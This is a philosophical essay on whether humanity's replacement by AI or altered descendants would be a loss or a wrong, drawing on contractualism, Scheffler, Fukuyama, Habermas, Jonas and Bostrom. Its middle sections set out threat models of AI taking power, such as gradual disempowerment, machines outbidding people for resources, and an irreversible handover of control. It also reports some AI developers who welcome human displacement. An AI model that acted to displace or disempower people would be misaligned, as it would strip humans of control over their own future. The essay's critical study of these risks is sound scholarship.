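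Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died defending a town in 1944, for example, may have hoped only that its people would live in peace, as they have for eighty years. If their grandchildren decide to have no children, his sacrifice has brought its benefits in one sense but fallen short in another. She also doubts that we have a duty to make a sacrifice more worthwhile just because we can. An aunt who gives up holidays to pay for her nephew's piano lessons would achieve more if he became a concert pianist, but he does not wrong her by becoming a vet.

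She also criticizes the argument for assuming that people benefit from coming into existence. Much of the value that extinction would take from the soldier's sacrifice is in good lives that nobody will lead, and Narveson would deny that anyone misses out on those.

The dead also made sacrifices for causes we are glad failed. If every sacrifice for posterity created a duty to carry on the cause, we would have a duty to continue the Crusades. A narrower duty is more plausible. People who have accepted a gift that others sacrificed greatly to make, and meant for later generations too, should not throw it away for a trivial reason. A generation that ended humanity on a whim would violate this duty, but one that had a serious reason, such as saving other species, would not obviously do so.

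A related argument holds that the end of humanity would be bad because it would leave human endeavours unfinished, even if it wronged no one. Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that his attitude to humanity's future depended on its past, which he found an exciting story with "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Jonathan Knutzen takes up this idea in "Unfinished Business" and asks what it could mean to call the human project objectionably incomplete. Masons began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, their successors stopped work in the sixteenth century, and builders finished it only in 1880. If everyone had lost interest in 1870, they would have left something splendid undone, whether or not they owed the medieval masons anything. But humanity has never agreed on a plan, and some of its longest endeavours, such as science, may have no end. It seems more accurate to speak of many projects, each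 of which gives people a reason to continue only if it is worth finishing.

People who think extinction would be harmless often say that nobody would be left to regret it. Cohen and Frick could answer, as May did about art, that what they want to preserve is good whether or not anyone misses it. Scheffler's argument implies that people would feel the loss beforehand, but only if they knew extinction was coming. Kaczmarek and Beard can point to people who died long ago, since most of us think it wrong to break a promise to a dying man even after he can no longer find out. An equivalence theorist such as Torres would count the distress people felt beforehand as bad, but not the absence of people afterward.

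### Three kinds of successor

Three hypothetical futures help test how far these arguments count against replacement. In each, *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but nobody killed anyone to bring this about. In the first, people altered their genes and added to their brains a little in every generation until they became a different species, though every child had parents who raised it. In the second, the last humans died childless and left artificial heirs who perform and add to human music, carry on human science and remember the dead. In the third, the minds that followed us are clever and perhaps happy, but they care so little about us that they have melted down our statues for the bronze.

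| Argument | Lost with altered descendants | Lost with faithful artificial heirs | Lost with indifferent minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our activities need successors | Little, if each generation feels at home with the next | Some of our personal connection to the future, and projects that serve human bodies | Almost every project that needs a future |
| We should keep valuable things that exist | Any valuable traits that people give up | Humanity itself, but few of its works | Humanity and its works |
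| Humanity has final value | Nothing, if humanity can outlast the species | Humanity, or nothing, depending on what humanity is | Humanity |
| We should not waste past sacrifices | Little or nothing | Little, unless people made them only for human descendants | Benefits still to come |
| We should finish what people began | Little | Projects that only humans can finish | Nearly every unfinished project |

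In a footnote, Scheffler considers a case like that of the artificial heirs, in which humans are about to disappear but a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerges. If we wanted only for someone to share our values and continue our traditions, this species might do just as well as future humans, and humans without our values would not satisfy us. Scheffler thinks we also want humans to go on existing, even though we know that their values will change in ways we would not always welcome. The new species "might provide some consolation", but he doubts that it would seem just as good, partly because we want a personal connection to the future. He compares a future in which people who know us survive us to a party that we had to leave early, and he doubts that nonhuman persons could make it feel that way.

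Scheffler's argument might be weaker against faithful heirs than his footnote suggests, though it still has some force. The new species in the footnote appears suddenly, whereas the heirs would have grown up among us, and he says a lot would depend on how the newcomers' history was related to ours. A violin maker in the last human generation who had taught one of the heirs her craft could picture it at her workbench after her death. Being useful to the last humans would not be enough, since the robots he imagined nursing them would do nothing to carry on their projects.

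Even devoted heirs could not carry on every human tradition. Scheffler describes traditions as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation, and says participants can see themselves as custodians. Machines could be excellent custodians of number theory, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who checks it. Mozart's Requiem would be harder to carry on. The heirs could sing every note, but Mozart wrote for people who had buried their friends and were going to die themselves. Minds that could restore themselves from a backup might understand his music only as we understand the rites of a vanished religion. Cooking would fare even worse if the heirs couldn't eat, and research into a cure for human cancers would have no purpose without humans to treat.

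Cohen's argument is the least affected by the heirs' devotion. Even if they might look after our paintings better than we do, humanity would still be gone, and no amount of loyalty would make up for that, just as a perfect replica of the village church would not be the church. This holds for particular value. Personal value is more fragile because it depends on someone with a special relation to the thing, and the granddaughter's attachment to her teapot dies with her. Anyone who shares Cohen's bias has a reason to keep humanity, but a large enough improvement could outweigh that reason.

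His argument also gives people more to regret about altered descendants than the other arguments do. If parents edited away their children's need for sleep, dreams might vanish without anyone deciding to abolish them, just as Middle English disappeared without anyone setting out to destroy it. Someone with Cohen's bias could count this as a loss even if the sleepless were happier. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would not have to, as long as humanity survived the change.

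Whether humanity's heirs would betray the dead depends on what the dead were working for. If a woman leaves money to the school in her village, her trustees may not give it to a better school in the next county. People who made sacrifices specifically for their human descendants might likewise object if machines received all the benefits. Others hoped to advance knowledge or beauty, and they might be delighted with heirs who cherished both. Most of the dead never considered the question, so it is hard to say that a peaceful succession would betray them.

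Similarly, humanity's heirs could finish some of its projects but not others. They could prove theorems that we could not and complete our dictionaries. But people have also tried for thousands of years to live together without war or poverty. If humanity died out before managing this, its heirs could not finish the project even by living in perfect peace forever, because the aim was to change how humans live.

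The indifferent minds would preserve almost nothing that any of these arguments gives people reason to keep. But the arguments leave out how well those minds' own lives would go. Someone who relied only on them would see little difference between a galaxy of happy minds that had forgotten us and a galaxy of bare rock. Most people would see a very large difference, so the loss of humanity and its works can't be all that matters.

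## Who would be wronged by a replacement, and could anyone consent to it?

Something valuable can disappear without anyone being wronged. If the last speakers of a language raise their children in another because it is more useful, the world loses a language, but it is hard to name anyone they have wronged. So even if Cohen and Frick are right that the end of humanity would be a loss, we still need to ask whom it would wrong. The people displaced by a world of happy machines might have a justified complaint even if that world would be better than ours.

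### What each person could reject

Contractualism is a moral theory built around such complaints. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's famous version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Suppose a tannery wants to pour its waste into a river because treating it would add a few pence to the price of every pair of shoes. The waste would make families downstream ill. A mother who lives there can reasonably reject a principle that lets the tannery do this, because her burden would be far heavier than any customer's. A million customers would each save a few pence, but contractualists don't add these savings together, because each person can object only on her own behalf.

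Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to the end of humanity in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or early death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because someone who is never conceived has no burden to complain about, and the absence of civilisation burdens no one if nobody is left to miss it.

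This puts her close to Torres's equivalence theorists, who see no further loss once everyone has gone. But Finneron-Burns asks what would make extinction wrong, not what would make it bad. Someone could accept her argument and still agree with Parfit that the absence of humans would be a terrible loss, as long as they denied that the loss wronged anyone.

Living people can have a strong complaint against even a painless end to humanity if it traumatizes them. If Scheffler is right about the infertile world, secretly sterilizing everyone would cause even people who had never wanted children to lose much of their interest in life.

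Contractualism also reverses the total view's ranking in the earlier worked example, where Replace beat Keep because it added so many happy artificial minds. A contractualist compares individuals one at a time. Each living person's welfare would fall from 50 to 30 if others imposed the replacement on her. If humanity carried on, the artificial minds would never exist, so none of them could complain. So any living person could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the replacement, however many happy minds it would create.

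Finneron-Burns goes further in her later paper on the meaning of "humanity". She argues that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. She concludes that this would be "no better" than extinction. That seems too strong, since the machines' lives could be good for them. But a contractualist doesn't need that conclusion, because she can accept that the machines' happiness improves the world and still deny that it compensates anyone for being replaced.

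### Do the unborn have a claim?

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that people who never exist cannot be harmed by not existing, and so have no claim to be brought into existence. They suggest that neither theory rules out such an "existential" claim. If the unborn do have one, extinction might wrong everyone who would otherwise have lived.

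Defenders of humanity should hesitate to rely on existential claims, because if unborn children have a claim to exist, it is hard to see why artificial minds that nobody has built should lack one. In the worked example, each artificial mind would gain a life worth 60, while each living person would lose only 20. If possible minds can complain, the living no longer have the strongest complaint, and even a contractualist might have to favour replacement. Existential claims also have the very odd implication that a couple who stopped at two children would owe a justification to every child they might have had. Humanity's defenders are safer agreeing with Finneron-Burns that only those who exist at some time can have complaints.

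### Killing everyone, or having no children

If machines or their makers killed everyone, each victim would have a complaint of her own. Her complaint would be just as strong if the killing were painless and unexpected, since she would still lose the rest of her life.

People can also complain about the risk of being killed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that the bad case for advanced AI was "lights out for all of us", as Torres reports in Truthdig. We let strangers impose risks such as traffic on us because the danger is small and nearly everyone benefits from roads. Advanced AI might bring large benefits too, and a man dying of cancer might accept a gamble that his healthy neighbour would refuse. A contractualist has to weigh the sick man's complaint if the gamble is refused against his neighbour's complaint if it is taken. But neither of them gains anything from happier minds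 living after them, so a developer can't cite those minds to justify the risk to either.

Extinction is very different if people freely choose not to have children, and this is the only kind Benatar permits. Nobody dies early, and although the last people might be sad and lonely, they would have chosen this, so a contractualist has little to object to. Someone who sees a further loss could still plead with them to change their minds.

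The choice might be less free for people who decide late. Suppose a woman wants a baby when almost everyone else has stopped having them. The maternity wards and schools have closed, and her child would have no playmates. She can reasonably ask for a midwife and a teacher, but not that other women have babies to keep hers company. A childless ending wrongs nobody only if people who want children can still have them and bring them up decently.

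### Losing influence without being attacked

People might also lose control of the world without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. People also steer them deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The effect of the systems' dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

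Workers make things for other people and spend their wages on what others have made. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the American economy, and wages have made up around 60 per cent of it for over a century. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because someone pays for her work too. If AIs did all these jobs better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that kept humans in charge out of loyalty might go bankrupt. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the change.

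States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines policed the streets, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

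Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with its believers, which limited how much harm it could do. AIs could invent ideas and pass them on to other AIs, so an idea could keep spreading even if it was disastrous for humans.

The obvious remedies can create new problems. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer still. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

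People might be comfortable at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, they could grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

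Their account shows how replacement could happen without a war, but some societies have looked after people they didn't need. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. These cases are only partly reassuring, because Norway still needs its teachers and police officers, and pensioners have children who work. But they suggest that institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them, which would give people some time to strengthen those institutions.

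*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, firms and governments would still need people. But it would only have to continue until machines could do most work better and more cheaply than people.

### Who could complain about a slow decline?

A manager who replaces two bookkeepers with a program may owe them notice and some money, but her decision alone doesn't replace humanity. No other single decision in a gradual replacement would look much worse. Contractualists can still criticise such decisions, because they judge acts by the principles that would allow them. One fishing boat does no noticeable damage to a fishery, but a village can reasonably reject a principle that lets every boat catch unlimited fish. Similarly, people could reject a principle that let firms and governments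 hand any job or decision to AI whenever it paid, with no guarantee that everyone else would keep an income and a say. They would find it harder to justify a ban on all automation, since that would deny sick people better and cheaper medicine.

It is less obvious what people could complain about if they stayed rich and healthy. They could complain that they had lost control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the systems that supply their food. People can also have control at one level but not another. A man might decide what to eat and whom to marry while having no influence over whether his city will exist in fifty years.

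Chin and colleagues also summarise three forms of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AIs might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Comfortable people could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Their comfort would then depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge, and they could do nothing if that goodwill ran out. This insecurity burdens each of them, so it gives them a complaint. Finneron-Burns considers reasons that concern extinction, and this complaint isn't among them.

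Some people may also keep control after others have lost it. The machines would have human owners, at least for some time, so most people might lose their influence to a small number of other people, whether or not those people later lost theirs to machines. Many of the complaints about a slow decline would then be against human beings.

### What do people think?

People who study threats to humanity often hold that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that left some survivors. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested whether other people agree. They surveyed 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought human extinction should be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with catastrophes that nearly wiped humanity out.

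Schubert and colleagues conclude that an important reason many people don't find extinction uniquely bad is that they focus on the immediate death and suffering and think less about the long-term consequences. That is close to Finneron-Burns's view of what makes extinction wrong. But participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant giving up a utopian future, so they were not simply equivalence theorists. Their judgment depended partly on the future that extinction would prevent.

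A successionist might welcome that last result and say that happy machines could provide the utopia. But a person who regrets the loss of a wonderful human future may not think a wonderful machine future would make up for losing it, any more than Scheffler did. Surveys about the danger of AI don't settle this either, because people who worry about the danger can hold different views about what successors would be worth. Torres's essay in Truthdig, for example, cites a 2023 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

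The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, said that many AI researchers are excited about a future of endless leisure paid for by a universal income. She said the idea is very unpopular with the American public, because most people want a job, even if they would like shorter hours. If she is right, people might reject obsolescence even if they were offered a generous income.

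### Who could agree to it?

Sun also described meeting influential people in AI who didn't care whether humans stayed in control or preferred that they didn't. One told her he worried less about what would happen to humans than about their staying in charge: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Another said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun did not name them, and she doesn't think their view is common inside AI companies. But she argued that so few people can build the most advanced systems that their personal beliefs matter a great deal, while ordinary people have hardly any way to influence them.

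The man who worried about the monkeys may consent to his own replacement. He could give his job to an AI, leave it his money and have no children. But even with his expertise in AI, he can't consent for Sun, who told Qureshi that she found such attitudes worrying, or for a fisherman in Ghana who has never heard of him.

A vote would be fairer than a decision by a few developers, but it might not be enough to justify replacement. Majorities may raise taxes or build motorways against a minority's wishes, partly because the losers keep their basic rights and may win a later vote. A majority that voted to kill or sterilise everyone would take away both those rights and the chance of a later vote, so it would have no more right to do this than a single developer has.

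A majority may have more freedom to hand over power without harming anyone. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, and they can take that power back. Voters could let AIs make many decisions on similar terms. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, an arrangement that voters could reverse when they agreed to it could become impossible to reverse in practice. After fifty years, nobody might know how to run the electricity grid, and the government might no longer care whether people went on strike.

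Even if every adult consented to an irreversible handover, those who later changed their minds could not undo it. Suppose all six billion adults agreed, but each year 1 per cent of those who still approved changed their minds. After ten years, nearly 10 per cent, or more than 500 million people, would object. People do sometimes make permanent choices, as Les Knight did when he had a vasectomy at 25, but his choice didn't prevent anyone else from having children. A permanent handover would bind about two billion children who were too young to consent, and everyone born later.

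People also need to know what they are consenting to. If Roden is right, nobody can describe the strangest successors in advance. Supporters of faster AI also describe their aims differently. According to Truthdig, the investor Garry Tan says effective accelerationism does not mean replacing humans with robots, while Guillaume Verdon, its co-founder, agreed that the consciousness the movement wants to preserve need not be human. Both may be sincere, but a voter who supported the movement because of Tan's description would not have consented to a future in which that consciousness is not human.

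There is also no body that could consent on humanity's behalf. Chin and colleagues note that a group can lose the ability to set goals if its members cannot "come together" to choose them. Richard Sutton treats the lack of anyone who speaks for humanity as a reason to think nobody can stop succession, but it is an equally good reason to think nobody can authorise it.

### Do important changes need everyone's consent?

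Someone may object that this standard would forbid nearly all progress. Nobody held a worldwide vote on the steam engine, and if every important change needed unanimous consent, one person could block a vaccine.

But contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind a change, not whether everyone actually agrees to it, and the answer often depends on the terms of the change. Sun gave the example of twentieth-century American factories, where owners who brought in new machines often had to negotiate with unions and promised safer work and wages that would rise with productivity. Most office workers facing AI today have no union to bargain for them. A worker who could reasonably reject automation that left her with nothing might have no good objection if it left her safer and better paid.

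It is much harder to find terms for permanent exclusion from power that everyone would have to accept. A person who keeps her income but loses all influence has no way to protect that income. Conscious AIs, if there were any, could make the same complaint about a principle that kept them under human orders forever. So the argument supports sharing power on terms that neither side could reasonably reject, rather than either side's claim to rule alone.

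### No generation consented to the next

A successionist can still reply that people have never consented to their replacements. No Victorian bishop agreed that his great-grandchildren could stop going to church, and he would have objected if asked. Each generation grows old, loses power to younger people with different values, and dies. We don't think the young need permission from the old to take over, so the successionist can ask why artificial minds should need ours.

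This reply is right about values. The bishop had no authority over what people would believe a century later, and we have none either. If we demand that our successors agree with us about everything, we are asking for a power that no earlier generation had or should have had. The reply also shows that we can't object to a change merely because we never voted for it.

But the bishop lost his influence because he died, not because his descendants pushed him aside. While he lived, he could vote, preach and try to win the young over. His generation could also have children and bring them up as they liked, so they had some part in shaping their successors. Those successors grew old in turn and had to give up power, which allowed the next generation to correct their mistakes. Artificial minds that could copy themselves and never aged might never have to give up power.

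Many of the European settlers who took land from Indigenous peoples across North America believed they would put it to better use. The people they displaced had not consented, and we don't excuse the settlers by saying that every generation gives way to another. If artificial minds took the world's land and energy from living people, or left them too poor to raise children, they would be much more like these settlers than like our descendants.

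To rely on the comparison with human generations, a successionist would have to offer living people what the old normally have. They would keep their homes and votes, they could argue with the newcomers, and their children could share power with the newcomers. Artificial minds that joined the world on these terms might need no more permission than our grandchildren do, but they would not replace us, because humans would still have descendants.

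## Can human values be defended without a fixed idea of human nature?

Even if no machine ever replaces us, our descendants might change themselves until we would hardly recognise them as human. Anyone who wants human values to survive has to say which changes would preserve them and which would destroy them. There are two objections to the obvious approach, which is to identify an essence that every human being has and nothing else does, and forbid anyone to alter it. Critical posthumanists, who deny that humans differ in their very being from animals and machines, object that powerful people have described this essence in ways that leave out women, colonised peoples and disabled people. An essence also seems to rule out all change. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, an essay on Land and his admirers, argues that people who try to entrench humanity as we know it turn an "open-ended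 starting point" into a dogma.

Humanists who give up the idea of a fixed human essence have the opposite problem. If "human" can come to mean anything, even the indifferent minds that melted down our statues could claim to be human, and these humanists would struggle to say what those minds had failed to preserve.

### Who has counted as human?

CASTAC's *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere*, an essay on an anthropology blog, follows Foucault in treating "the human" as an image people have constructed. Those who construct such an image tend to model it on themselves. Aristotle thought that women's reason lacked authority and that some people were slaves by nature. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory to defend the conquest of the Americas. In 1927 the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials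 had labelled feeble-minded. Aristotle, Sepúlveda and the Virginian officials all chose a trait they believed they had, and gave lower standing to people who seemed to have less of it.

There is plenty of historical evidence for the charge. But Sepúlveda's opponent, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, replied that all peoples are human and have reason and free will. Without that claim about human nature, he would have struggled to say what Sepúlveda had got wrong. The charge counts against using a trait to decide who has rights, but not against every general claim about human beings. Carrie Buck, for example, needed a general rule that nobody's rights depend on how intelligent officials think they are.

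People who defend a human essence usually want it to settle both whom we must protect and what we may not change, but it is hard for one definition to do both well. If humans are everyone with human parents, Carrie Buck is protected, but so are children whose capacity for love was edited away by their parents, and the definition gives no grounds to object to the editing. Defining humans as everyone who can reason and love does give those grounds, but it makes Buck's standing depend on a test of her abilities.

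### Fukuyama's Factor X

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that if we strip away everything accidental about a person, such as her skin colour, wealth and talents, something remains that entitles her to the same basic respect as everyone else. He called this Factor X, the combination of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. He thought it depended on genes typical of the species, so biotechnology could damage it. He also wanted an argument that unbelievers could accept. In *Sorry, Our Souls Just Died*, Fukuyama (2002) acknowledges that Christians trace human dignity to God's image, but denies that Aldous Huxley or C. S. Lewis thought religion was the only way to understand what being human means.

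Fukuyama's main worry was political. People have equal rights, he thought, because they share a human nature, and enhanced people who no longer shared it might claim more rights than everyone else. Discussing his book *Our Posthuman Future* in May 2002, he said that we should steer technology towards treating illness and away from redesigning human beings. That would allow doctors to repair the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, but not allow parents to buy their son a better memory.

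The line between therapy and enhancement is blurred in places. A vaccine gives a healthy child defences she would otherwise lack, and a drug that slowed ageing would also prevent heart disease. Fukuyama can reply that regulators routinely draw rough lines, for instance when they allow a stimulant for children with attention disorders but not for students before exams.

A reviewer in The Christian Century agreed that rights must be based on human nature but found Factor X an insubstantial account of it, and asked about faith, hope and love. Any list of essential traits will draw this complaint, because people disagree about what matters most about being human. Such lists also face the argument from marginal cases, since some humans never develop reason or language.

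Some traits, such as cruelty, are also typical of our species but not worth keeping. Fukuyama replied that our good and bad traits are closely connected. People who never felt jealousy, he thought, would never feel love either. If he is right, removing a bad trait could remove a good one too. That risk is a good reason to study each change carefully, but it doesn't justify a general ban, because some bad traits may be removable without harming good ones.

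### Being born and not made

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based his argument less on a list of human traits than on how one generation treats the next. A woman whose parents pushed her to become a pianist can, as an adult, argue with them, give up the piano or decide that they were right. If they had instead chosen her genes to make her musical, they would have acted before she could respond, and arguing with them later would not change her genes. Habermas feared that such a woman might not see herself as the author of her own life or as the equal of the people who had designed her. Someone who had the same genes by chance would have no designer to resent. He accepted genetic changes that prevent very grave diseases, since we can presume that the child would agree to them.

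Parents already make choices that their children can't undo. A girl brought up speaking only Welsh will never have had French as her mother tongue. A better memory would also give the pianist more choices. Nick Bostrom made a similar reply to Hans Jonas, who feared that the living would hold power over defenceless later generations. Bostrom pointed out that our descendants will probably have better technology, so if they dislike being healthier and cleverer, they can reverse the changes.

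Being able to reverse a change is a good safeguard for health and memory, but not when the change affects whether people would *want* to reverse it. If parents made their children a little more obedient, the children might never use the technology that could undo the change. Habermas's argument is strongest in cases like this, where it needs only the idea that each generation should be able to question what the last one did to it, and not a fixed human nature. The same idea applies to artificial minds, whose designers could influence almost everything about them, including whether they objected to being designed.

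### Genuine human life

Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) because he thought technology had outgrown older moral theories. Kant could assume there would always be people, but we can't. Jonas therefore proposed that we act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He added that when everything is at stake, we should give a gloomy forecast more weight than a hopeful one.

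Jonas's reason was that humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for anything. If they vanished, so would responsibility, and he thought a responsible person must care whether it continues to exist. Equivalence theorists ask to whom we owe this. Jonas answers that we owe it to the idea of humanity and not to any future person, but few of them will find that satisfying. A successionist could accept his reasoning and say that a responsible machine would do just as well.

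Jonas's argument depends heavily on what he means by "genuine". He rejected the utopian hope that true human beings have yet to appear. He thought people had always been genuinely human, because being human includes the capacity for both crime and kindness. So he could object to a world of people bred to be always content, even if they lived for ever. He gives much less guidance about parents who want their daughter to be taller or to remember more.

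### A gift and a task

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), by the Vatican's Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education, offers a religious defence. It warns against valuing people for the work they can do, and holds that everyone, including an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old man, has the same dignity because God made everyone in his image. This protects vulnerable people much better than Factor X does, since nobody has to pass a test to have this dignity. The document also treats intelligence as something people exercise with their bodies and with one another, and says that people can learn from an illness or a sunset in ways no device can match.

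An unbeliever can adopt the rule without accepting the religious reason for it, and belief doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Sepúlveda and las Casas were both Catholics who believed that humans are made in the image of God, but they disagreed about the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

A year later, the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, addressed transhumanism and posthumanism in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It finds the transhumanist hope of immortality naive and arrogant, and regards posthumanism in the strict sense as an escape that starts by devaluing human beings. It also repeats Jonas's imperative almost word for word. The Commission believes that people have a specific form, which comes from the immortal soul and finds its measure in Christ. But it also calls each person's identity both a gift and a task to be worked out over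 a lifetime, so its view of human nature allows people to change.

The Commission's complaints about enhancement are mostly moral. It suspects that resentment of the body is a poor starting point for progress. It also fears that an enhanced elite would leave everyone else behind as a primitive humanity "doomed for extinction", and it notes that nobody has said who would have the power to decide. Unbelievers can share all these worries. But the Commission's only guidance on how far enhancement may go is that people must balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible", and reasonable people will disagree about where that balance lies.

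### Dignity in more than one form

The defences so far leave open whether beings who had changed a great deal would lose their dignity. Bostrom (2005) argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that they need not. He separates the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade people from the fear that posthumans would threaten those who stayed as they were. He answers both with a concept of dignity broad enough to cover many possible posthumans as well as humans, which he says would remove a double standard. We don't think people lost their dignity when they learned to read or moved to cities, although their ancestors might have found them very strange, so we need a special reason to expect the next change to degrade us.

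"Dignity" can mean a moral status that everyone has equally, which is why nobody may torture a prisoner, however badly he behaves. It can also mean an excellence that some people have more of than others, as a general who stays calm in defeat has more than one who screams at his staff. *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008) concentrates on this excellence and holds that beings other than humans can have it too. Technology might raise or lower it. A drug that helped an angry man control himself could make him more dignified, but one that kept him cheerful at his wife's funeral would not.

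Bostrom is right that being posthuman wouldn't in itself deprive anyone of dignity. His reply to the fear that posthumans would threaten ordinary people is less complete. Equal formal status would not stop the stronger group from mistreating the weaker, and posthumans with more of the excellence might decide that they deserved more of the status too, which is close to what Fukuyama feared. Bostrom's concept helps to settle whom we must protect, but a dignity that covers everyone who exists doesn't give anyone a reason to make sure that humans go on existing.

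### Values as a practice

People preserve some things without agreeing on their essence. English has changed so much since *Beowulf* that most modern readers need a translation, and no single feature makes every version English. Yet speakers have passed it on without a break, corrected one another's mistakes and added what they needed. Human values may be similar. Friendship, honesty, mourning and care for children have no official definition, but people learn them from others, argue about them and change them.

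A humanist who bases human values on a shared practice, rather than a definition of human nature, can use that practice to argue against exclusion. In 1848, women's rights campaigners at Seneca Falls, New York, rewrote the American Declaration of Independence to say that all men *and women* are created equal, using a value they had inherited to criticise the people who had handed it down. Excluded people can make this kind of criticism more easily when values rest on a practice, because nobody has to agree on a new theory of human nature first.

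Practices can also be cruel, as duelling and foot-binding were, so a humanist who relies on practice can't defend a custom simply because people have it. But people can use one part of what they inherit to judge another. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Negarestani also wants people to keep revising what "human" means, but he wants them to do it by reason alone, whereas a practice includes affection, grief and a child's first attempts to share.

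Several recent calls for a new humanism take this approach. In Vox, Sigal Samuel objects to defending only humans as they now exist, because "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming reshaped our jaws, she notes, and algorithms are reshaping our attention. She finds Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human", in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, insufficient as a guide to the future, and wants humanists to say what our species should become. She turns to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who considers the older humanism naive. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor takes up the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to make themselves, because nature doesn't tell them how to live. Her humanism can therefore welcome new technology, but in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* she objects to calling today's chatbots nearly "superhuman", because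 this leaves out what matters most about being human.

Such calls can be empty. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "human flourishing" 17 times in one conversation, and that Vice President JD Vance combined reassurance about workers with a case for deregulation. The phrase commits a politician to very little unless the people it refers to can object to what he does. Palladium instead proposes that people stop serving grand collective dreams and pursue their own plans. That is good advice for people who have power over their own lives, but it doesn't protect them from slowly losing that power.

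The CASTAC essay asks a more radical question, "Why human flourishing?", and asks who said it should be the goal. Human beings did, and they need no outside authority to care how their lives go. The essay instead expresses the hope that people will come to see themselves as shifting patterns in a consciousness that extends "from plant to implant to the planetary", a goal that would need at least as much defending.

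### What one generation may do to another

A practice can die out, so a defence of human values also needs a rule limiting what one generation may do. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. Usufruct is a legal right to use someone else's property without ruining it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the fruit but may not cut down the trees. Jefferson mainly wanted to keep earlier generations' debts and laws from binding the living, but the same principle forbids the living to leave nothing for their children.

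Under this rule, each generation may change the human values it inherits but may not abolish them for others. A person may give up music, company or sleep, but may not make them unavailable to everyone who comes later. Cohen wanted people to keep valuable things partly for the sake of those things, whereas this rule protects the people who would otherwise inherit them.

The table shows how the defences differ on three choices parents might make. Some of the verdicts are inferences, because Jonas and the Commission give no rule about memory.

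| Defence | Preventing a grave inherited disease | Doubling a child's memory | Making a child content with anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | Yes | No | No |
| Habermas | Yes | No | No |
| Jonas | Yes | Perhaps, if the risk is small | No |
| International Theological Commission | Yes, by acceptable means | Doubtful | No |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as it might lower her dignity |
| Inheritance | Yes | Yes, if other children can still live well without it | No, since she could never reject it |

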